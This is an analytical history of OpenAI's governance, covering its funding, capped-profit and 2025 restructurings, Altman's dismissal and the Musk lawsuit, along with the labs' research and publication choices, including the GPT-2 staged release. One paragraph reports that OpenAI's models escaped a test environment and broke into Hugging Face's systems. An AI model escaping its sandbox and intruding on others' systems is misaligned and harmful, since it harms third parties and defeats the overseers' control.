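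Karpathy then suggested, in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". He argued that OpenAI could not pay for research on Google's scale. If it published its research, Google could copy every advance and apply it with far more computing power, so OpenAI might be helping Google "for free". He thought that becoming a for-profit company would attract investors, but that building a product would take attention from research and the investors might push OpenAI in the wrong direction. He suggested that Tesla, with OpenAI's help, might sell self-driving cars within two or three years and use the revenue to fund AI research.

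Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman the next day and called Tesla the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". He wrote that even then, the chance of being a counterweight was small. Musk ran Tesla and Karpathy worked there, so both had an interest in the plan. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September, during a discussion of buying a chip company through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. OpenAI claims that its staff did not want to work at Tesla.

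According to OpenAI's summary, Musk's view that January was that OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. He was less definite in his email of 31 January, where he saw two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and "perhaps both simultaneously". He did not call Tesla the only option until he had read Karpathy's email.

Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI. He called the moral high ground its biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its duty should be to humanity. A little over a year later, he and Sutskever announced the for-profit company.

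Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that he was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest as Tesla did more AI research. According to OpenAI, he told staff at a farewell meeting on 20 February to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. His donations had let OpenAI put off seeking investors, and his exit gave the remaining leaders more reason to look for them.

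### The capped-profit company

Altman was soon designing a company in which investors could make only a limited profit. In March 2018 Zilis told Musk that four or five large corporations were interested in investing with returns capped at 50 times their money. She wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons". The structure OpenAI announced on 11 March 2019 capped first investors' returns at 100 times their money.

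The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the returns without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company and said it needed billions of dollars for computing, staff and supercomputers.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most 100 times that, or $1 billion. If the stake earned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion, but if it earned $600 million, the investor would keep it all. The cap therefore made no difference unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, which its leaders thought possible. They expected a successful AGI to create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff, and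 they promised lower caps in later rounds.

The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter. This 2018 statement of principles includes a promise about avoiding a late-stage race. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. In 2022 Altman texted Musk that the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

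The board also had rules for conflicts of interest. Only a minority of its members could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, and only members without stakes could vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. Three of the eight members, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, were employees. One of the outsiders was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. The foundation's stake would not make Hoffman personally richer, but OpenAI weakened the rule by not explaining whether a director in his position could vote on those matters.

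### Microsoft's billion

In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI was still renting machines from Google three years after its founders had set it up to keep Google from controlling AGI.

Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019. It became the preferred partner for bringing OpenAI's technology to market and OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would spend much of the money on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft did not get a board seat or a right to choose the chief executive. OpenAI later explained that Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, and that the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

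Worry about Google helped lead Microsoft to become OpenAI's largest investor, as it had earlier motivated OpenAI's first donor. In a June 2019 email, which a court released in 2024, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Bill Gates and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he had become "very, very worried" after looking at the gap between Google's AI capabilities and Microsoft's.

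When OpenAI announced the capped-profit company, it planned to focus on research and to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Fifteen months later, it started selling access to its language model GPT-3. Microsoft invested again and by 2023 had committed about $13 billion in total.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public, and neither it nor any other investor had a vote.

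By Monday, Nadella had offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back and the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

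The directors had used the power that the 2019 structure gave them, and the law did not stop them. They lost because the staff could leave together. Another company was offering the staff computers, money and a licence to their existing work, and DeepMind's researchers never had a comparable offer. OpenAI's employees were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made those shares worth far less. Musk had told Sutskever in 2017 that the ability to leave was his greatest power. Sutskever had disagreed, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff used that power against a board that included him.

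The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Their public announcement accused Altman only of a lack of candour, which gave employees little reason to accept the loss of a popular leader. Toner later said on a podcast that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If the directors had said this on the first day, they might have won over some of the staff. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

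According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could have been true if destroying the company would have slowed a dangerous technology. But Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, and most of them would have continued the same work there, where no nonprofit could overrule them. The offer made it harder for the board to put the mission first.

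### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI next proposed to end the nonprofit's control by turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would only own shares. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under state law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in this case all of humanity.

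OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against the original plan, says more bluntly that the attorneys general rejected that plan.

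The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion. The foundation is now the largest charity in the US, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

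The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out 20 commitments that OpenAI agreed to. The foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote on directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its information.

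| | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Public benefit corporation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit's board runs the company as general partner | Foundation appoints the company's directors |
| Duty to the mission | Comes before investors' returns in every decision | The only consideration on safety and security; weighed with shareholders' interests elsewhere |
| Investors' profits | Capped, at 100 times for the first round | No cap |
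| Nonprofit's share of profits | Everything above the caps | About 26 per cent, plus rights to more shares |
| Conflicts of interest | Only directors without stakes vote | Most directors must be independent, as the company's board judges |

This arrangement gives the foundation a good deal of power, with important limits. Its control lasts only as long as it holds the Class N shares, which its board may give up. It would have to give Bonta 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that removed its sole right to appoint directors. He would then have time to sue, but the memorandum does not give him a veto. Others may also share the foundation's power to remove directors, because that power, unlike its power to appoint them, is not described as "sole".

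The restriction on financial motives depends heavily on which decisions count as matters of safety and security. Releasing a model a month early to beat a competitor is a commercial decision, but it is also a safety matter because it leaves a month less for testing. OpenAI has not published its definition of safety and security matters, or the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

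Removing the caps changed when the nonprofit benefits. The table below uses an invented figure of $1 trillion for the total that investors and employees could have received under their caps. It leaves out the foundation's rights to extra shares and any new shares the company may issue.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26 per cent of the shares |
|---|---|---|
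| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit is better off with shares unless total profits exceed about $1.35 trillion. It can also sell some shares and spend the money now, instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. It loses most if OpenAI builds an AGI that captures a large part of the world economy, which is the outcome OpenAI designed the caps for.

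The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps more than $500 billion, because he thinks it still owned most of the company's future profits before the change. The estimate depends on how likely the extreme outcomes are, which nobody knows, so it can't be precise. But he is right that the nonprofit's claim to all profits above the caps was worth something, even before OpenAI had any profits.

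Altman justified the change by pointing to the competition. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes his letter of May 2025, in which he wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". Investors apparently cared about removing the caps, even though competition might have kept any single company from earning enough to reach them. *Obsolete* also reports that investors in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could claw back tens of billions of dollars if the company failed to remove the nonprofit's controls by certain dates. Investors could also buy uncapped shares in competitors such as Anthropic and xAI, which made it harder for OpenAI to keep offering capped returns.

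According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft lost its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from it. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until others verify that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

### How the foundation has used its powers

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values. That was too strong even then, since the board had tried to impose its judgement by dismissing Altman. Kolter gave more evidence against it in May 2026, when he testified that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. He did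 not say which models or for how long, so the delays may have affected OpenAI very little.

The most detailed criticism comes from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. Earlier that year, the campaign had warned that OpenAI's leaders would lose their legally enforceable duty to put the charitable purpose first. The attorneys general secured that duty for safety and security, but not for the rest of the business.

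In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed all 20 commitments and judged that OpenAI was keeping, or presumably keeping, 13 of them and might be breaking three. Those three concern the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the resources that the company owes the foundation, and the independence of its directors. The campaign opposed the restructuring and had only public information, so its negative findings do not prove a breach. Its positive findings are not much firmer, since it presumed compliance with eight of the 13.

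The campaign's case about staffing is stronger. Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaign found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them supervise the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the foundation's committee can stop the company's releases. When the campaign did its review, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so overruling the company would usually have meant overruling a board they belonged to.

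The foundation has also been slow to spend its wealth. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes, or roughly 0.02 per cent of its year-end wealth, though it had received its shares only two months before the year ended. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is still less than 1 per cent of its wealth, while American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent a year.

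In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and decided they did not need to stop it. It is not publicly known whether anyone told Kolter's committee before the attack. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation. The committee can halt a release, but it may not hear of problems during training and testing in time to prevent accidents.

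That September, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Paul Christiano, who has a long record in AI safety, would join the foundation's board and Kolter's committee. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback while at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He wrote that he did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on course to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low, and that he was joining because he thought OpenAI could greatly reduce that risk. If he stays off the company's board, he may also help the foundation meet its late October 2026 deadline for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

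### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of "stealing a charity" with Microsoft's help, and asked the court to undo the move to a for-profit structure. OpenAI's lawyers answered that the organization had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit and could not have developed advanced AI without billions of dollars.

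The court decided neither point, because on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected it, but she adopted it and dismissed his claims. The law gives a plaintiff a limited time to sue after he knows, or should know, about a harm. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and the jury found that any harm to him had come before those dates.

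The emails help explain that finding. Zilis told Musk about the plan for capped returns in 2018, and Altman sent him the draft announcement of the new company in March 2019. OpenAI says Musk's only comment was a request to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In October 2022 he complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch", but by then even the latest cut-off date had passed.

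Musk called the result a technicality and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As far as press coverage shows, he has not yet done so. His company xAI has appealed there, but in a separate lawsuit that accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The verdict left OpenAI's structure in place, but International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) notes that, because of the timing of the claims, the court did not have to fully examine whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

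### Was the capital worth the price?

OpenAI's leaders say they could not have pursued the mission without investors. The best evidence for this comes from people with no reason to help them in court. Musk wanted a for-profit company in 2017 and told OpenAI in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. Karpathy reached a similar conclusion about the cost, although he thought Tesla should pay. No lab in the 2010s kept up with Google on donations alone.

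This is a good argument for the 2019 company if OpenAI had to build AGI itself. But under its Charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. A smaller nonprofit could have studied safety, tested other companies' systems and advised governments for much less than $10 billion. Karpathy's warning about helping Google for free applies mainly to research that makes AI more capable. If Google had copied OpenAI's safety methods, that would have been a success. However, a lab that wasn't at the frontier might have struggled to hire people like Sutskever, and companies could have ignored its advice.

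The need for capital is a weaker defence of what OpenAI gave up in 2025. By then it had raised tens of billions of dollars with a nonprofit in control and capped returns. Investors wanted better terms, and OpenAI's competitors for funding offered them. Keeping the caps would have been expensive, but OpenAI might have managed it by growing more slowly or selling a larger part of itself. Its first plan would also have removed the nonprofit's control. OpenAI's leaders evidently did not consider that control essential to the mission, since they kept it only after two attorneys general intervened.

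## Did different purposes lead to different research and release decisions?

A lab's stated purpose was a fairly good guide to the problems it worked on at first. It was a worse guide to how much the lab published or whether it would work for the military, because competitors, staff and owners had more influence on those decisions. DeepMind and OpenAI had similar purposes, and at first they resembled each other and differed from Google Brain and Facebook. This changed as OpenAI built its biggest success on a Google Brain invention and DeepMind began to hold back papers that might help its competitors.

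### What the labs chose to study

DeepMind's founders thought a machine could become generally intelligent by learning from experience, so they concentrated on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind their Atari program. After each attempt, the program adjusts its network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Games suited the method because they keep score automatically, and a program can play millions of them without breaking anything.

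DeepMind also turned to science. Its AlphaFold program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Working out that shape in a laboratory can take biologists months or years. AlphaFold learned mostly from structures that biologists had already solved. In an international test in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as experimental results, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Protein shapes had little to do with search or advertising, so the project is good evidence that DeepMind's purpose affected its research. But DeepMind could afford it only because Google was willing to pay for years of work with no obvious product.

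OpenAI, which Musk and Altman had founded to counter DeepMind, began with nearly the same research agenda. Besides its Dota program, it built a robot hand that by July 2017 could solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, was a "key path to AGI". Brockman wrote in January 2018 that AlphaGo and Dota had shown this path to be credible. Sutskever reported in July 2017 that DeepMind had also borrowed from OpenAI, using one of its algorithms to teach simulated figures to run obstacle courses.

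The two labs' shared aim probably explains much of this resemblance, since neither game-playing programs nor robot hands earned money. But several of OpenAI's first researchers, including Schulman, had specialised in reinforcement learning before they joined and might have continued that work at any lab that let them.

Google Brain worked on problems closer to Google's products, including translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary, so they were slow to train and tended to lose track of early words. In 2017 Google researchers, several of them at Brain, introduced the transformer, which handles all the words at once. The network turns each word into a list of numbers. It then calculates how relevant every other word is to that word, and mixes in their numbers in proportion. In "Maria thanked the nurse because she had stayed late",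 the numbers for "she" can draw heavily on those for "nurse". GPUs can do these calculations in parallel, so engineers could train much larger networks on much more text.

OpenAI then used the transformer for a different purpose. In 2017 its researcher Alec Radford had trained an older kind of network to predict the next character in millions of Amazon reviews. The network learned to track whether a review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. In June 2018 Radford and his colleagues applied the same idea to the transformer, training a model called GPT to predict the next word in a text. Because the text provides the right answers, such a model can learn from almost anything people have written.

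OpenAI moved towards language gradually, as the results improved, and kept its older plans at first. In a December 2018 update to Musk, Altman described Dota and the robot hand before mentioning "fast progress on language". He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot the next year.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had more than ten times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as GPT. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. It could answer some questions and summarise texts without training for those tasks. It scored 70.7 per cent on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, compared with a previous record of 63.7 per cent and human scores above 92 per cent. OpenAI expected further improvement with more data and computing.

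Researchers outside OpenAI also expected this. Baidu's Silicon Valley lab had published evidence in December 2017 that errors fall predictably as networks and their training data grow. Dario Amodei, who helped lead OpenAI's language work, had worked on speech recognition at that lab before joining OpenAI. His career may explain OpenAI's confidence in larger models better than OpenAI's mission does. The transformer and much of the early evidence for scaling came from companies that spoke mostly about products.

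Facebook's lab studied images, translation and many other subjects, and gave away both its papers and its software, including PyTorch, a set of tools for building neural networks. LeCun believed in open science, but openness also suited the company. Facebook earned its money from advertising, so it lost little when others used its research, and engineers who had learned PyTorch elsewhere were easier to hire. Other labs benefited too. OpenAI, for example, later adapted RoBERTa, a language model Facebook had released, to detect text written by GPT-2.

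### The argument over openness

Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the Slate Star Codex blogger, questioned its promise to spread AI widely. In *Should AI Be Open?* he imagined two developers starting from the same published research, one who takes care to make AI safe and one who does not. The careless developer would finish first because safety takes extra time.

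Suppose a careful lab is 12 months ahead of a careless one and needs six extra months to make its system safe (the numbers are invented). If the careful lab keeps its research secret, it can do the safety work and still finish six months ahead. If it publishes everything as it goes, it has no lead, and the careless lab finishes six months earlier.

Alexander acknowledged that openness could also protect people. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness will give many people systems of similar strength, so nobody can use the only powerful one to dominate everyone else. Whether openness is wise therefore depends largely on how suddenly AI improves and how hard it is to control, which nobody knew in 2015.

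In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, and that labs should probably always be open about their safety methods and goals. He was more worried about labs sharing source code and scientific results as they approached advanced AI. This would narrow the gaps between competitors, so a lab that used any safety method that slowed it down might be unable to win. He also pointed out that the answer depends on whose interests count. Faster progress might help people alive today, who could otherwise die before seeing the benefits, while future generations would lose far more from a catastrophe than from a delay.

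OpenAI's leaders discussed this problem within weeks of the launch. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released emails, sent Musk a link to Alexander's post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within an hour. He accepted that if AI improved suddenly and safe AI was harder to build, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, he wrote. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

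OpenAI had publicly promised three weeks earlier to encourage its researchers to publish. It was partly open about its reservations. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired* which said that OpenAI was giving away its research for now but might later decide not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He explained the openness as a benefit to the world and did not mention recruitment. Researchers who joined OpenAI because it published its work could not have known that its research director saw publishing partly as a way to recruit people like them.

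Sutskever's plan was also hard to carry out safely. A lab cannot take back research it has published, and methods that look harmless on small computers may become powerful on larger ones. OpenAI would also have to notice when it was getting close to building advanced AI, and by then openness might be costing it money as well as creating danger. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether money or safety had led it to stop publishing.

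### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first publicly committed to its plan to become less open in April 2018, when its Charter said that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, describes OpenAI as the only prominent lab making that argument publicly at the time. The thesis draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. In February 2018, two months before the Charter, some OpenAI staff helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that asked whether researchers should delay publishing some findings for security reasons.

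GPT-2 was the first real test. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that staff had experimented with the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". He recalled that most people, including himself, were confused about how much to worry.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion. In May it adopted "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse. The sizes in the table come from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues,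 2019). OpenAI had first listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8 per cent | Let researchers experiment with a weaker model |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | About half | Useful applications and little evidence of misuse |
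| November | 1.5 billion | All of it | Barely more convincing than the August model, and no strong evidence of misuse |

Between releases, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger models under legal agreements. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the August model 6.72 and the May model 6.07. By this measure, releasing the August model already carried most of the risk. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists.

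OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of text from the full model, which OpenAI said was not accurate enough for use on its own. Such a detector can still be wrong about most of the text it flags. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human posts, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones.

OpenAI also monitored public websites and forums that spread disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but almost no plans and no working tools. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the participants' interest to press coverage of GPT-2's launch, so OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of some of the people it was worried about. OpenAI could not see what governments or skilled criminals were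 doing, so it learned little about the most capable groups.

Others could also undermine the plan by releasing similar models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he would publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two Brown University students published one, partly to show that it was possible. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, since large language models were the best tools for detecting fake text. By the time OpenAI released the full model, others had published larger ones. Some labs followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially withheld the largest versions of Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news.

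### Caution or publicity?

Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. OpenAI gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration of the model it was withholding, according to Fortune (2025). Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of, and concluded that OpenAI had "intentionally" inflated the story, according to The Next Web. LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor, mocked OpenAI's "puffy press release" in a post that Zeus News republished.

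The digital rights group EFF was more careful in its criticism. It left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Researchers could not check the warning without the model. OpenAI had also based its decision on what people might do with the model, before it had evidence that anyone would.

OpenAI's defenders thought it should take precautions before such evidence existed. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered people who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI said it had never claimed to know the model was dangerous. It was concerned about text generators in general, and it wanted researchers to work out publication rules before a truly dangerous system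 existed.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave the best version of this defence in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said that anyone who built AGI would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staged release did little good for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

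The timing gives the critics some support. OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than four weeks before its capped-profit company, when it needed investors and staff, and it ended the announcement by saying it was hiring. But the Charter and the report on malicious use had set out its concerns a year earlier, and OpenAI then spent months on monitoring and partnerships that received much less press coverage. OpenAI probably both worried about misuse and welcomed the attention. The precaution would have been more convincing if OpenAI had shown the full model to sceptical researchers before showing it to journalists.

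In hindsight, OpenAI was early with its decision on GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by 2024 anyone could train a similar model for about $20, and much larger ones were freely available. He was discussing an essay by Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, that reflected on the decision and on how hard it is to time a prediction correctly, even when the underlying idea is right.

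Staged release also works only if the lab keeps control of the larger model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI, a British company, let people use its image generator through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model 12 days after the hosted service opened.

OpenAI's purpose probably made it quicker to worry about GPT-2, since few other labs had publicly committed to publishing less. But labs without such a purpose could be cautious too. Google announced the chatbot Meena in January 2020 and held the model back while it considered the risks. Google had a valuable reputation to protect, which can make a company careful even without concern for humanity's future.

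### How much the labs publish now

OpenAI never released GPT-3 for download. From 2020, customers sent their text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, which let OpenAI charge for every use and cut off anyone who broke its rules. Shevlane considers this a bigger break with scientific practice than the staged release of GPT-2, which only delayed researchers' access to the model.

The arrangement served both safety and profit, so it is hard to say which mattered more. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or computing. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share so much in its early years. His 2016 email shows that he had expected from the beginning to stop sharing.

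*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Google and DeepMind together produced 969 papers, more than any of the universities. Microsoft produced 369, OpenAI and Meta 64 each, and Anthropic 62, though Meta's count is probably too low because the survey did not collect papers from the company's own website. Google has far more researchers, so its total does not prove that it was more open per person. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs outside Google that spoke most about humanity, published very little of the public research. OpenAI's papers received 278 citations each on average, compared with 72 for Google's.

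Several of these institutions published fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues found a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. One explanation they offer is that DeepMind deliberately published less for competitive reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Another explanation is that DeepMind had changed from a research lab into the maker of Gemini, Google's main AI product, and its staff had less time to write papers.

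Part of the fall may only reflect a delay in adding recent papers to the database, since counts also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbot to protect. But a delay would not explain why DeepMind's fall was so much steeper. DeepMind probably did become more secretive after Google merged it with Brain and gave it a product to defend, though the survey cannot show by how much.

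OpenAI warned about misleading text in 2019, yet Strauss and colleagues found only eight papers on misinformation from all five companies in more than five years, compared with 53 from the universities. They cite OpenAI's report on GPT-2 as an example of earlier interest in what happens after a model's release, and argue that companies now concentrate on testing and training models beforehand. They found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for a few keywords, so they will have missed some. They also campaign for companies to disclose more. Even so, a company has an obvious reason not to publish evidence that its product misleads people.

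Labs also disclose less about the models themselves than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their data, computing and the effects of their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also made some criteria harder to meet.

Competition can make a lab more open too. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August, OpenAI released two downloadable language models, its first since GPT-2. Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in July 2025 that Meta, which had given away its Llama models, would need to be careful about what it open-sourced as AI approached superintelligence. OpenAI and Meta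 both had new competitors, though their stated purposes hadn't changed very much.

OpenAI has also changed its explanation for its caution over GPT-2. In March 2025 it attributed that caution to an older belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and one of the people behind the staged release, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release had been gradual and had shared lessons at each step, which is how OpenAI says it releases models today. The documents from 2019 support him, since OpenAI justified the delay by citing spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which depends on a sudden leap to AGI.

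### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Military work also tested the labs' stated purposes, because they would be paid for something many researchers thought was wrong. Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, in September 2017. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's involvement, which most of the company's employees had not known about. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

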